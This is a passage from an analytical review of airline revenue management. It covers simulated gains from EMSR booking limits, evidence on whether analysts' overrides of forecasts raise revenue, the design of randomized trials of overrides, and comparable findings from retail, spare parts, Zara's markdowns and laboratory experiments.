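Aircraft were fuller with the simplified fares than with the traditional ones, but total revenue fell by $9,500, or 15%. The value of booking limits rose from about $3,100 to $4,100, which made up for little of the loss. Some of the fall in revenue came from the lower top fare, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fare conditions.

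In Belobaba's 2002 results, a traditional airline that matched a low-cost rival lost as much as 8–9% of its revenue by dropping advance purchase rules, and 13% or more by dropping Saturday night stay requirements. Network control reduced these losses but couldn't eliminate them.

He concluded that seat control matters more as fare conditions disappear, but Wilson's figures suggest this holds only while some condition still keeps business travellers out of the cheapest class. When he removed the advance purchase rules, EMSRa's gain for an airline without competitors fell from about 8% to 2% at 90% demand, and from 37% to 3% at 120%. Late customers could now buy the cheapest ticket whenever it was open, so the airline's forecasts of demand for higher fares probably kept falling. Belobaba reported that many airlines in 2004 were using manual overrides to make up for systems designed for the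 old fares.

### What the results mean for an airline choosing a system

An airline should estimate what a new system would earn if competitors did nothing, and what it would earn if they copied it. The difference is the gain it could lose to copying. In Wilson's test with one flight per airline, copying removed none of the gain at 90% demand and more than a third of it at 120%. An airline paying for software over ten years should base the price mostly on what the system would earn once copied, since competitors can usually buy something similar.

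An airline should also estimate the cost of waiting. In Wilson's simulation, the second airline lost 1.4% when its rival adopted EMSRa at 90% demand, leaving it nearly 10% worse off than if it had adopted EMSRa too. A gap that large would justify acting fairly quickly if the airline had no booking limits.

Wilson compared EMSR with accepting every booking request, which few airlines do. Neither simulated airline had analysts holding back seats by hand, so his results support having booking limits but don't show that software sets better ones than analysts do. An airline with competent analysts already has some of the 8% gain, but the simulation doesn't measure how much.

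### What the simulations assume

The modeller decides how simulated passengers behave, and the results are sensitive to that decision. Wilson reported revenue with and without EMSRa under several assumptions. For a single airline at 90% demand, his figures imply these gains from EMSRa:

| Assumption | Approximate gain from EMSRa |
|---|---|
| Wilson's standard passengers | 8% |
| Leisure travellers will pay less (about the third-highest fare) | 3% |
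| Leisure travellers will pay more (above full fare) | 12% |
| Everyone travels for leisure | 1% |
| Two thirds travel on business, instead of one third | 12% |

The same rule's simulated gain ranges from 1% to 12%, depending on who the passengers are and what they will pay. A simulated gain of 8% is therefore a poor prediction for an airline that doesn't know which passenger assumptions fit its own market. Comparisons between two methods may be more reliable, since both face the same passengers, but they also depend on these assumptions. When the PODS developers changed their formula so that fewer customers bought a more expensive ticket, Lee found that total revenue fell and the gain from network methods grew.

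Wilson also left out cancellations and no-shows, so he regarded his gains as an upper bound. More detailed models can include them but still need assumptions about behaviour. Fukushi, Delgado and colleagues (2022) built a separate simulator of airline competition, *CHAIRS*, based on passengers' choices. Two simulators with different assumptions ranking the same method first would be better evidence than many more runs of either one.

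The simulated airlines usually have no analysts. Average demand typically stays the same from one simulated day to the next, so past bookings are a good guide to future ones, and no cup final moves to another city. A person with outside information would have nothing to add. Nor can a simulated airline suffer from an analyst who panics over one bad week. (Some researchers have since simulated analysts' corrections for unusual demand, which section 9 covers.)

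### Would an industry without analysts react too slowly?

Bacon, in *Why being passive can be unhealthy for revenue management*, argues that full automation could harm the whole industry even if it helped each airline. Forecasting systems react fully to a change only after a consistent trend appears. If every airline relied on one without intervening, all would sell too many cheap seats when demand rose and hold back too many seats when it fell. An airline that improved its schedule or service would also wait longer for the extra revenue, because its forecast would be slow to include the new customers.

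Bacon adds that an alert airline would gain more from noticing a fall in demand than a rise. It can respond to a fall by opening cheap seats before its competitors and winning passengers from them, but when demand rises, it can't charge more while they still offer low fares. He expects this to lower fares across the industry.

His first point is plausible. When every airline is slow to react, none benefits from the others' mistakes, and some revenue is lost. However, an airline could make its system react faster or give it other data, such as competitors' fares, instead of relying on an analyst. A faster system would also react more to chance.

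The claim about rising demand is weaker, because it depends on whether competitors have seats left. In the two-airline example, A limited its cheap seats while B kept selling them. B sold out, and A's revenue rose by half. Wilson's results at 120% demand follow the same pattern. When demand rises enough to fill aircraft, an airline can benefit from a slow competitor. Bacon's argument holds better on flights with empty seats, because a customer who can't get a $150 fare from one airline can buy it from another.

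When demand falls, much of the alert airline's gain may come from its competitors. This gives one airline a good reason to employ analysts, but it doesn't show that the industry earns more when every airline does. The industry gains only if the cheap seats attract people who would not otherwise have flown, and if the revenue from those sales exceeds the revenue lost when passengers who would have paid more buy the cheaper fares.

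Bacon offers no measurements, and he acknowledges that no airline has gone fully passive and that analysts often override too much. Testing his argument would require a simulation in which demand shifts without warning and some airlines have analysts who recognise the shift only part of the time. The result would depend heavily on how often the analysts were right.

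## Whether airline analysts' overrides raise revenue

When an analyst closes the $150 class on a flight, the airline never finds out what the flight would have earned with the class open. Talluri and colleagues had the same problem in their trial at Iberia, because an airline can use only one method to control a given flight on a given day.

Comparing the flights that analysts changed with the flights they left alone doesn't reliably show whether the changes raised revenue, because analysts don't pick flights at random. Suppose an analyst changes ten flights because of a conference and leaves ninety alone. The ten earn $25,000 each on average and the ninety earn $22,000. The conference may explain the whole difference, since those ten flights would have sold well under the system's own limits too. If they would have earned an average of $25,500 without the changes, the analyst reduced revenue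 by $500 a flight, even though the comparison suggests a gain of $3,000.

Overrides on weak flights can also get too much credit. Some flights fall behind their forecast only by chance, and their bookings would have recovered without an override. An analyst who opens cheap seats just before the recovery will probably believe that the cheap seats caused it.

Little published evidence avoids these problems. In *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management*, Rennie and colleagues note that few researchers have measured what analysts' interventions achieve, and that experiments on a live system carry significant risks. Talluri and colleagues believe, from conversations in the industry, that a number of airlines have run trials like Iberia's without publishing the results.

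### The US Airways experiment

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at US Airways that separated the effect of the revenue management system from the effect of its analysts (Zeni 2003, *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems*). The Iberia comparison did not separate them, because it tested new software alone against old software plus analysts. Zeni concluded that analysts' work with the system "adds up to 3 per cent in incremental revenue".

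Rennie and colleagues summarize the result differently, writing that analysts accounted for around 3% of the *additional* revenue generated during the study, which would be far less than 3% of total revenue. If an airline would earn $5 billion without revenue management, and its system and analysts together add 5%, or $250 million, the analysts' share would be $7.5 million.

| Reading of the 3% | Analysts' contribution | Per analyst, in a department of 50 |
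|---|---|---|
| Up to 3% of all revenue | up to $150 million | up to $3 million |
| About 3% of the additional revenue | about $7.5 million | about $150,000 |

On the first reading, the department brings in many times what it costs. On the second, it may bring in little more than the cost of its salaries, office space and training. Even the first reading implies a figure well below Bacon's $20–40 million per analyst, which credits analysts with everything the system earns.

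Zeni's own wording deserves more weight than a one-sentence summary by other researchers, and it most naturally means that revenue was up to 3% higher with analysts than without them. That makes 3% the most that analysts added, perhaps on one group of flights or in one period. The average could be much lower, so multiplying an airline's whole revenue by 3% could greatly overstate what its analysts add.

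The result also depends on the system the analysts were correcting. If the forecasts at US Airways were poor, analysts had plenty of errors to find, and the same people might add less to a better system. They might add more at an airline whose fares have few conditions but whose system still assumes that demand for each fare class is independent.

### Scoring adjusted forecasts

An airline can check whether an analyst's adjustment improved a forecast more easily than whether it raised revenue, because the airline can keep the system's original forecast for comparison. The check is still difficult because both forecasts predict demand, while the airline records only bookings.

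Suppose a $250 fare class has had average demand of 18 with a standard deviation of 5, and the system forecasts 18. An analyst who knows about a conference forecasts 26. Exactly 26 people want the class, but the airline closes it after 20 bookings.

| Compared with | System's error | Analyst's error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded bookings (20) | 2 | 6 |
| Demand estimated by unconstraining (23.3) | 5.3 | 2.7 |
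| True demand (26) | 8 | 0 |

The analyst's forecast was exactly right, but if the airline compares both forecasts with bookings, the analyst's error looks three times as large as the system's. Unconstraining correctly ranks the analyst's forecast as more accurate but still understates its advantage, because it assumes that demand on this flight followed the usual bell curve. The analyst changed the forecast because this flight was unusual.

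Mukhopadhyay, Samaddar and Colville (2007) proposed a method for measuring the performance of adjusted and unadjusted forecasts and, according to Rennie and colleagues, found that an airline can earn significantly more if its analysts can reliably improve the forecasts on critical flights. This finding concerns the value of better forecasts, and an airline still has to establish that its own analysts produce them.

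The emphasis on critical flights makes sense because a better forecast can't raise revenue on a flight where every class would stay open anyway. An analyst who improves forecasts for a hundred half-empty flights but worsens the one for a full flight could have high average accuracy and still lose the airline money.

### Correcting unusual demand in a simulation

A researcher who simulates demand knows how many people wanted to fly and can compare revenue with and without a correction. Rennie and colleagues simulated a single service with 200 seats and seven fares from 175 to 400 (no currency is given). Half the customers were tourists, who mostly booked early, and half were business travellers, who mostly booked late. Each customer had a highest acceptable fare but bought the cheapest ticket on sale.

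On ordinary departures, 240 people wanted to travel on average. On unusual ones, the number was 12.5% or 25% higher or lower. The researchers calculated revenue with limits based on the ordinary forecast, and again with limits based on the correct forecast for the unusual departure. They did this for flights with expected demand of 90%, 120% and 150% of the seats, and the table shows the average change in revenue from correcting the forecast:

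| Actual demand compared with the forecast | Change with EMSRb | Change with EMSRb-MR |
|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | +7.5% | +6.9% |
| 12.5% lower | +3.6% | +4.4% |
| 12.5% higher | −2.5% | +3.3% |
| 25% higher | −4.2% | +7.4% |

With EMSRb-MR, the version that allows for buy-down, a correct forecast raised revenue whether demand was unexpectedly high or low. With ordinary EMSRb, a correct forecast raised revenue when demand was unexpectedly low but reduced it when demand was unexpectedly high, so an analyst who correctly raised the forecast would have reduced the airline's revenue.

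The researchers attribute this to EMSRb already holding back too many seats for expensive classes. Suppose it holds back ten too many. If demand is unexpectedly high and nobody corrects the forecast, the extra customers fill those ten seats. If an analyst raises the forecast, EMSRb holds back even more seats, and some of them stay empty. When demand is unexpectedly low, an uncorrected forecast adds to the excess, so correcting it is especially valuable.

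EMSRb probably held back too many seats here because the forecast counted customers by the highest fare they would pay. Many had already bought cheaper tickets, so the system kept seats they no longer needed. The conference override in section 6 gained about $900 under the same rule, but customers in that example bought only the class the airline expected them to buy.

Careless analysts could therefore get better results than careful ones if their mistakes happen to offset a bias in the airline's system. Rennie and colleagues argue that nobody should want an automated system to depend on undetected errors. Replacing the rule is a better remedy, but an analyst responding to a conference three weeks away can't do that.

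Corrections generally added more revenue on busy flights. With EMSRb-MR, they added between 0.4% and 2.9% to revenue when expected demand was 90% of the seats, and between 5.0% and 16.2% when it was 150%. Larger corrections didn't always add more. At 120%, correcting a 25% fall in demand added only 2.0%, while correcting a 12.5% fall added 4.1%. No single figure is a reliable estimate for an airline's own flights.

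#### What the gain is worth across all flights

The mean of the four averages for EMSRb-MR is a 5.5% gain, but it applies only to unusual departures. In most of their tests, the researchers assumed that one departure in twenty was unusual. At that rate, if all departures earn about the same, perfect corrections would raise total revenue by roughly 0.3% (5.5% divided by 20).

That is a tenth of Zeni's upper figure. If US Airways' analysts did raise total revenue by 3%, either unusual flights there must have been far more common or more costly, or the analysts must have done much more than correct a few of them. They may, for example, have corrected a fault in the system that affected every flight.

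Even the 0.3% gain depends on analysts catching every unusual departure before the first booking. Experts in the network study by Rennie and colleagues said that analysts could correct roughly one departure in a hundred at most. At that rate, the gain falls to less than 0.06%, unless analysts choose the departures where corrections add the most revenue.

#### Finding the right departures

To help analysts choose, Rennie and colleagues wrote a program that looks for unusual booking patterns. It uses each departure's bookings so far to forecast the rest of its booking curve, measures how far the complete curve lies from the others, and flags the most extreme. The researchers scored the program by averaging the percentage of unusual departures it flagged and the percentage of ordinary ones it did not flag.

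Simpler methods found unexpected falls in demand more easily than rises. A fall in demand reduces bookings, but a rise may hardly change them, because the cheap classes close at the same limits as before. The program largely avoided this problem by comparing the whole shape of the booking curve, including the period before any class closed.

The detection method found demand changes of 12.5% and 25% about equally well whether demand rose or fell, but for changes of 5% its score was at best around 75%. If it caught 75% of unusual flights and correctly ignored 75% of ordinary ones, then among 2,000 flights, 100 of them unusual, it would give analysts 75 useful alerts and 475 false ones.

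The simulated analysts handled these alerts perfectly, entering exactly the right forecast whenever the flagged departure was unusual and leaving the forecast alone whenever it was ordinary. Real analysts would change the forecasts for some ordinary flights and get the size of many corrections wrong. The simulation therefore shows how much revenue a perfect analyst could add, but not how much of it a real analyst would.

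All the methods performed poorly at the start of the booking period, when they had little data. The gain from correcting flagged departures was highest soon afterwards, when the program had enough bookings to detect a problem and the airline still had seats to sell at different prices. The researchers conclude that until the program has enough bookings, the airline needs an analyst's knowledge or other information from outside the booking data.

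The researchers also ran the program on 1,387 departures of one Deutsche Bahn train service. It flagged 66 of them, or about 5%. Thirty matched public holidays and other known events, and the other 36 had no obvious explanation. Company experts reviewed the flagged departures and thought most would have benefited from a correction. However, they already knew how the bookings had turned out, and nobody measured the revenue.

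### Why analysts at one airline kept their forecasts too high

Hortaçsu and colleagues studied a US airline whose forecasts were 15% too high on average. They concluded that correcting this bias would reduce revenue unless the airline changed other things too.

The airline sets booking limits with a program based on EMSRb, which had hardly changed in 25 years. The program combines all future demand into a single later period and does not account for recalculating the limits the next day. It also treats each flight separately, so it counts a customer who finds one flight too expensive as lost, even if she buys a ticket on the airline's next departure. Both simplifications tend to make the program undervalue seats and sell them too cheaply.

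The pricing department makes this worse by filing very low fares. Suppose a $100 fare would sell 50 seats and a $120 fare would sell 45. The higher fare would earn $5,400 instead of $5,000, so $100 is too low even if the aircraft has plenty of room. In a January 2023 draft, Hortaçsu and colleagues compared the lowest fare on file with the revenue management department's own estimates of demand and found that the fare was too low in this sense in 98% of cases.

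EMSRb can't correct a fare like that. If a flight is not forecast to fill, the program leaves the lowest fare open and customers buy it. Analysts can't remove the fare either, but they can make the program close the cheapest classes by inflating the forecast enough.

Customers paid fares that were too low on 38% of flights instead of 98%. The analysts weren't responsible for the whole difference. Some flights would have been busy enough for their cheap classes to close anyway, and advance purchase rules remove the lowest fares as departure approaches.

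#### Correcting one department at a time

The researchers then estimated demand themselves for 39 routes where the airline had no nonstop competitor, and simulated sales under the airline's actual program. They tested what would happen if one department changed its inputs while the other carried on as before.

In a test that multiplied the revenue management department's forecasts by factors from 0.25 to 5, lowering the forecasts reduced revenue. Raising them increased revenue by less than 1% at best, and achieving that gain required raising them by more than 50%. The analysts' exaggeration of the forecasts was therefore already close to the most profitable amount.

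The researchers corrected the pricing department's fares by removing every fare that was too low according to the revenue management department's demand estimates. Revenue fell by 5% and the number of tickets sold by 24%. The correction failed because the demand estimates were unreliable and the program still had all its old faults. Some of the fares that looked too low had been filling seats that would otherwise have stayed empty.

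| Simulated change | Revenue | Tickets sold |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's actual practice | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Pricing removes fares that look too low | 95.1 | 76.5 |
| One optimizer sets all prices, using the researchers' demand estimates | 114.3 | 97.8 |

The last row shows that the airline could have gained a great deal by changing everything together. The researchers could calculate this gain only for routes with at most two flights a day, and a real airline would also have to pay for the new system and the reorganisation. Business travellers would have been 23% worse off and leisure travellers 8% better off, measured by the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid.

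Hortaçsu and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their 2024 article, that corrections by one department alone don't increase revenue. In earlier versions, they interpreted the evidence less favourably to the departments. They wrote in a 2022 seminar abstract that teams did not optimally account for one another's biases, and that correcting one team's biases alone had little effect. By January 2023 they regarded each department's choices as the best response to the other's.

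That later interpretation goes further than the tests support. The researchers tried one change to the fares and changed the forecasts only by multiplying them all by the same number. A more selective change by either department might raise revenue. The researchers also took six of the analysts' seven kinds of adjustment as given, so the simulation provides no evidence on whether those six helped.

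They also did not test a forecast with exactly the average bias removed, which would mean multiplying it by about 0.87. The nearest factors they tried were 0.75 and 1. Revenue changed so little when forecasts rose that lowering them slightly might not cost much either.

The study gives a good reason to leave an inflated forecast alone until the airline has fixed the fares and the program. It gives a weaker reason to employ analysts to inflate forecasts, because a programmer could add 15% to every forecast with one line of code. To show their value, analysts would have to distinguish flights that need a larger change from flights that need none.

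### A fair trial of overrides

An airline could measure the value of its analysts' judgement by letting them propose overrides as usual and having a computer choose at random which ones take effect. Analysts pick the flight and the change before the computer chooses, so conferences, holidays and slow sales should be equally common among flights where the override takes effect and flights where it doesn't. Any systematic difference in revenue between the two groups then comes from the overrides.

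Airlines can run live tests. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) reports a pilot lasting several months in which an airline tested a new method for pricing ancillary products, the extras it sells alongside the ticket. The paper describes such field evidence as rare. Overrides of seat controls are harder to test than ancillary prices, because a seat sold to one customer can't be sold to another.

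#### How many flights the trial needs

The number of flights depends on how much revenue varies for other reasons. Suppose that after allowing for route, season and weekday, revenue per departure has a standard deviation of 15%. The airline wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accepts a 5% chance of a false result, in either direction, if overrides do nothing. The number of independent departures in each group is:

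n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation / effect)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false results and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For an effect of 3%, variation is five times the effect, so the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 25, or about 390. Halving the effect quadruples the number of flights, and so does doubling the variation:

| True effect on revenue per flight | Flights per group if variation is 15% | Flights per group if variation is 30% |
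|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 560 |
| 3% | 390 | 1,570 |
| 1% | 3,530 | 14,110 |

The 15% is an assumption, so an airline should calculate its own figure from past flights before it starts. Flights with overrides are often unusual, so their revenue may vary more than average.

A test of overrides needs far fewer flights if it randomly selects which proposed overrides to apply, rather than which flights analysts may override. Suppose analysts change one flight in twenty and gain 3% on each. If the airline allowed overrides on a random half of its flights and banned them on the rest, the average gain across the first half would be only 0.15%, because most of those flights would have no override. Detecting that gain would take nearly 157,000 flights in each group. Randomly selecting among proposals would take about 780 proposals in total, which analysts would produce from about 15,600 flights.

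#### What analysts should record

Before each draw, the analyst should record the proposed change, the reason for it and the source of the information. The airline can then find out whether overrides based on a known event do better than those made because a flight "looks strong". To detect a 3% effect separately for each type of override, however, it would need about 390 departures in each group for each type.

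The analyst should also enter how likely the predicted demand is. The conference override in section 6 raises expected revenue if the extra customers have more than about a 43% chance of coming. If an analyst often gives a probability of 70% and the customers come only a third of the time, the airline can see that the estimates are too high without waiting for the revenue results.

If the computer rejects an analyst's override, the analyst may try to get the same effect another way, for example by raising the bid price instead of adjusting the forecast. The airline should therefore lock flights with rejected overrides against further changes, except in emergencies such as a cancellation or a switch to a smaller aircraft. A flight changed in an emergency should still count in the group the computer assigned it to. Otherwise analysts could remove the flights that worried them most, and the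 two groups would no longer be comparable.

#### Effects on other flights

An override can move revenue from one flight to another. If an analyst closes the $150 class on the 9 a.m. flight, some of those customers will buy the airline's 11 a.m. flight, and the 9 a.m. result alone will make the override look worse than it was. Talluri and colleagues point out that underpriced flights outside the trial can also take customers from the test flights, which then perform worse than they normally would.

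The airline should therefore put neighbouring and connecting flights into groups, have the computer accept or reject all the overrides in a group together, and compare the groups' total revenue. Grouping means the trial needs more departures. If each group has ten departures and the correlation between their revenues is 0.2 after allowing for season and route, the ten provide as much information as about 3.6 independent departures. A trial that needed 390 departures with accepted overrides and 390 with rejected ones would then need about 1,100 of each.

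A large airline could collect that many flights in a few days, but spreading them over several months gives a more reliable answer. One storm or holiday would affect most of the flights in such a short period, and overrides that work in a quiet February may fail in July.

Overrides also affect later forecasts. If an analyst closes a cheap class on Monday's flight, the system uses that flight's bookings to forecast the following Monday's. The computer may reject the analyst's override on the second flight, but that flight still benefits or suffers from earlier overrides. To measure this longer effect, the airline would have to keep some routes free of overrides for a whole season and base their forecasts only on their own bookings. It would need many such routes, because each one provides only a single comparison.

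Revenue should be the main measure of analysts' overrides, even when they adjust forecasts. Judging analysts by forecast accuracy would penalise those at the airline Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, whose inaccurate forecasts were apparently earning it money.

Managers may object to rejecting overrides the airline believes in, but the cost is modest. If each of the 390 rejected overrides would have gained $900, as the conference adjustment did when the customers came, rejecting them would cost about $350,000. Some would have lost money, so the real cost should be lower.

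## What other industries show about adjusting automated forecasts and prices

Retailers and manufacturers can test overrides more easily than airlines. A shop can usually tell from its sales how many people wanted a product, unless it ran out, and changing one product's forecast has little effect on sales of most others. Researchers have compared thousands of adjusted forecasts with later sales, and two experiments in the car parts trade also measured profit.

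### Company demand forecasts

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) studied a pharmaceutical firm, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products, and a retailer. The data covered 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products, monthly at the manufacturers and weekly at the retailer. Each entry included the system's forecast, the final forecast after any change by staff, and actual sales.

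*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that staff at a food manufacturer changed 91% of their forecasts. Four forecasters at a retailer changed only about 8%, but they had more than 26,000 forecasts to make every week. That is about 520 changes per person per week, which leaves less than five minutes for each if they did nothing else. Airline analysts, with thousands of flights to review, are more like the retailer's forecasters.

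The table shows the forecast error as a percentage of actual sales, before and after staff made a change:

| | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
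| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Forecasts became more accurate on every measure when the manufacturers' staff lowered them. When the staff raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose by a third, because a few of the increases were badly wrong. Percentage errors exaggerate this contrast somewhat, because a forecast can be too low by at most 100% of sales but too high by any amount.

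Across all their changes, the manufacturers reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes, but that figure seems to cover only the forecasts that staff lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts staff changed, the improvement would have been about 9 points, still more than twice what they achieved.

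#### Why large downward changes did better

Fildes and colleagues also checked how often staff moved the forecast in the right direction. They split the changes at the median size for each company and direction:

| Changes in the right direction | Smaller changes | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 36% | 61% |
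| Retailer, forecast lowered | 77% | 82% |

A small increase at a manufacturer was hardly better than a coin toss. Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did better because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong, so people tend to make them only when they have reliable information. Small changes, in their view, are often tweaks, or hedges by someone who has heard a rumour. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers used the size of a change as a stand-in for the quality of the information, which they didn't measure.

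They attribute the poor results of upward changes to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing who expect a promotion to succeed. The manufacturers' figures fit this explanation well. When staff raised the system's forecast, it typically went from about 10% too low to about 9% too high. They had chosen the right products but raised the forecasts roughly twice as much as they should have. When they lowered a forecast, it typically went from 14% too high to 2% too low.

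When the manufacturers' staff adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction, their next adjustment also went the wrong way a third of the time. If they had only misjudged the timing of promotions, the next month's adjustment should usually have been right, so late promotions don't seem to explain the mistakes.

The retailer's results look very poor partly because its staff adjusted forecasts to avoid running out of stock, rather than to predict sales more accurately. If the system predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550. The analysts whom Hortaçsu and colleagues studied similarly inflated demand forecasts to get higher prices. In both companies, people used the forecast to make a decision, so nobody could tell from its accuracy whether the decision was good.

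#### What this means for airlines

Airline analysts probably overshoot too, since they can be right that a conference will raise demand but wrong about how much. Downward changes may not work as well for airlines. A food manufacturer that lowers a forecast doesn't change how many people want the product, but an airline that expects fewer $400 passengers leaves more cheap seats on sale.

Suppose 20 people would pay $400 if the $150 class were closed, but eight of them will buy the cheaper ticket if they can. An analyst cuts the $400 forecast from 20 to 12, so the $150 class stays open and exactly 12 people pay $400. The lower forecast looks perfect, although the airline has lost $2,000 from the other eight. Raising the forecast can look equally accurate, because closing the cheap class makes some people buy the expensive one. An airline that scored adjustments on accuracy, as the manufacturers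 did, could reward analysts for causing buy-down.

Airlines also make forecasts that don't control what they sell, and these are easier to judge. *Decomposing bias in expert forecasts* (Franses, 2010) examined forecasts of KLM's monthly revenue from April 2004 to December 2008. The airline's experts tended to forecast too high, mostly in 2008 as the economy turned down. Franses built a model to reproduce their forecasts from the season, the exchange rate, the oil price and American economic data. The model was unbiased, but the experts' typical error was 25% to 52% smaller, depending on how far ahead they were forecasting.

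Franses's comparison shows that a biased forecaster can still be the more accurate one, so an airline that finds a bias in an analyst's forecasts should try to correct it before taking the work away from the analyst. The comparison can't show how much KLM's experts improved the statistical forecasts they started from, because Franses didn't have those forecasts.

### Overriding a decision and overriding a forecast

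An inventory system at a chain of shops forecasts demand and then sets stock levels. Staff can override either step, and two field experiments on spare parts found opposite effects on profit.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha report that merchants' overrides of an automated tool's decisions reduced profitability by 5.77% at a car parts retailer. The overrides raised profit on products whose sales were still growing, but lost more on mature and declining ones.

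*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied a spare parts chain where merchants could change the forecasts fed into the stocking algorithm. For a comparison group of products, the chain used the algorithm's forecast unchanged. Merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

The results probably differ because a merchant who changes the forecast adds information and leaves the calculation to the software, while one who changes the decision also replaces the calculation. This supports Bacon's advice that airline analysts should change inputs instead of limits. But the experiments were separate, so differences in the products, merchants or algorithms could also explain part of the gap.

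The 2025 gain was also very uneven. The web appendix to the paper covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and ranks the products by their gross margin in the previous year (units sold multiplied by the margin on each):

| Products, by last year's gross margin | Effect of merchants' changes on profit |
|---|---|
| Top 30% | Clear gain |
| Next 30% | No clear effect |
| Next 30% | Small loss |
| Bottom 10% | No clear effect |

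The top tenth of products provided about two thirds of the net gain. The researchers estimated that the gain would have been about 7% larger if merchants had changed only the top 30% of products. The ranking uses the previous year's results, so a company can identify these products before anyone reviews them.

Merchants helped most where the algorithm had the least information. Their changes cut the average squared error by about 60% for growing products but hardly changed it for established ones. Even helpful merchants introduced some errors, but their changes removed about 1.75 units of squared error for each unit they added.

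For an airline, the closest equivalents are new routes, which have little booking history, and busy flights with many high-fare passengers. Analysts' time is probably best spent on these. The 4.92% figure doesn't apply to airlines, because it is a share of a parts chain's profit and can't be compared with the revenue gain of up to 3% at US Airways. Changing an airline forecast can also displace a passenger on a connecting flight, a risk that doesn't arise with brake pads.

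The 2025 experiment is still the better guide for an airline because Kesavan and colleagues measured profit as well as accuracy. The changes improved accuracy by about the same amount for products from large and small suppliers, but they raised profit more for products from large suppliers.

### Markdowns at Zara

Airlines and fashion shops both have to sell a limited stock before a deadline. At the end of each season, the clothing chain Zara holds a clearance sale that lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and a manager for each country decides every week which prices to cut. Zara introduced software that recommended the prices expected to earn the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

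When Zara extended its clearance-pricing software to other countries, managers often ignored the recommended prices. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed seven clearance sales between 2010 and 2013. In the first sale, managers of countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61% of recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46%. When managers overrode the software, they usually set a lower price.

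Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, so they had no obvious reason to prefer lower prices. But before the software arrived, they had been in the habit of cutting a price whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The price that earns the most revenue may leave some clothes unsold, and unsold clothes are easier to see than lost revenue. Managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the software's recommendation for each extra week the stock would take to sell out.

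For each additional price they had to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own shops became 2.6 points more likely to override, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Managers of Zara's own shops tended to reduce the extra work by merging prices, as they always had, whereas franchise managers apparently relied more on the software, although the evidence for them is weaker.

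In 2011 Zara changed the screen to show revenue from the sale as a share of what the stock would have earned at full price. This had no clear effect, perhaps because managers couldn't tell whether a figure of, say, 55 was good. In 2012 Zara added the same manager's figure for the same week of the previous year. Relative to the change among other managers, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then increased by about 9.5 percentage points.

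Zara made these changes everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to use managers of Zara's own shops as the comparison group, and the new screen may have influenced them too. Adherence rose most among the franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations and fell among those who had followed the most. Some of that could be chance, since extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Revenue also improved over these years, but the study doesn't show how much of this came from better adherence, or which overrides lost money.

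Empty seats could easily influence airline analysts the way unsold coats influenced Zara's managers. An analyst's screen should therefore show expected revenue next to the number of seats left, and compare it with the revenue that the system expects from its own limits. The screen should also show how uncertain the system's estimate is. Last year's revenue would be a poor comparison for a single flight, because the market may have changed, as it had at Iberia.

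### Laboratory experiments on selling seats

In a laboratory, researchers set the demand and can calculate the best decision exactly. Bearden, Murphy and Rapoport (2008), in *Decision Biases in Revenue Management*, ran three experiments in which people earned money by selling a fixed number of units before a deadline. The best policy is to set a minimum acceptable price and change it as units and time run out. Participants used this kind of policy, but they set the minimum too high when they had many units left and too low when they had few. Both mistakes lost significant revenue.

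An analyst with these habits would turn away $150 passengers while most of the aircraft was empty, then sell the last few seats too cheaply. When Zara's managers had a lot of stock, they made the opposite mistake and cut prices too soon. People evidently don't have one fixed bias that an airline could correct in every analyst. Zara's weekly reports showed managers their unsold stock, which may explain the difference, though neither study tested this.

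Cesaret and Katok (2025), in *A behavioral study of capacity allocation in revenue management*, gave people the even simpler task of dividing capacity between two classes of customer. Littlewood's rule solves this problem when the cheaper class books first. The researchers varied the order in which customers arrived and the ratio between the two prices, and in one version asked for only one decision, at the start. People still allocated capacity badly and lost revenue.

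How the researcher asks the question also affects the answers, as in Kocabiyikoglu and colleagues' comparison of protection levels and booking limits (section 6). An airline can reduce this effect by showing both numbers, for example "18 seats protected, 82 available at $250".

The results from Zara's shops and Bendoly's finding that people make more mistakes when they juggle tasks suggest that busy airline analysts may fall back on a habit rather than rely more on the system.

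These experiments support leaving the calculation to software, but they provide little evidence about analysts who have information the software lacks, because no participant received news partway through, such as word of an upcoming conference, that would change demand. Cleophas and Schüetze point out that designs based on Bearden's keep demand stable, and that those like Kocabiyikoglu's have people set a fixed limit without revising it as bookings arrive.

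### Rules for overrides

An airline should require a reason for every override, in a form it can analyse later. *Against Your Better Judgment* reports a survey of 149 forecasters in which 69% of companies claimed to record reasons for adjustments. None of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did it effectively. Three had software with space for notes, but when asked, staff couldn't explain past changes from their notes. A short list of standard reasons, with room for details, would work better.

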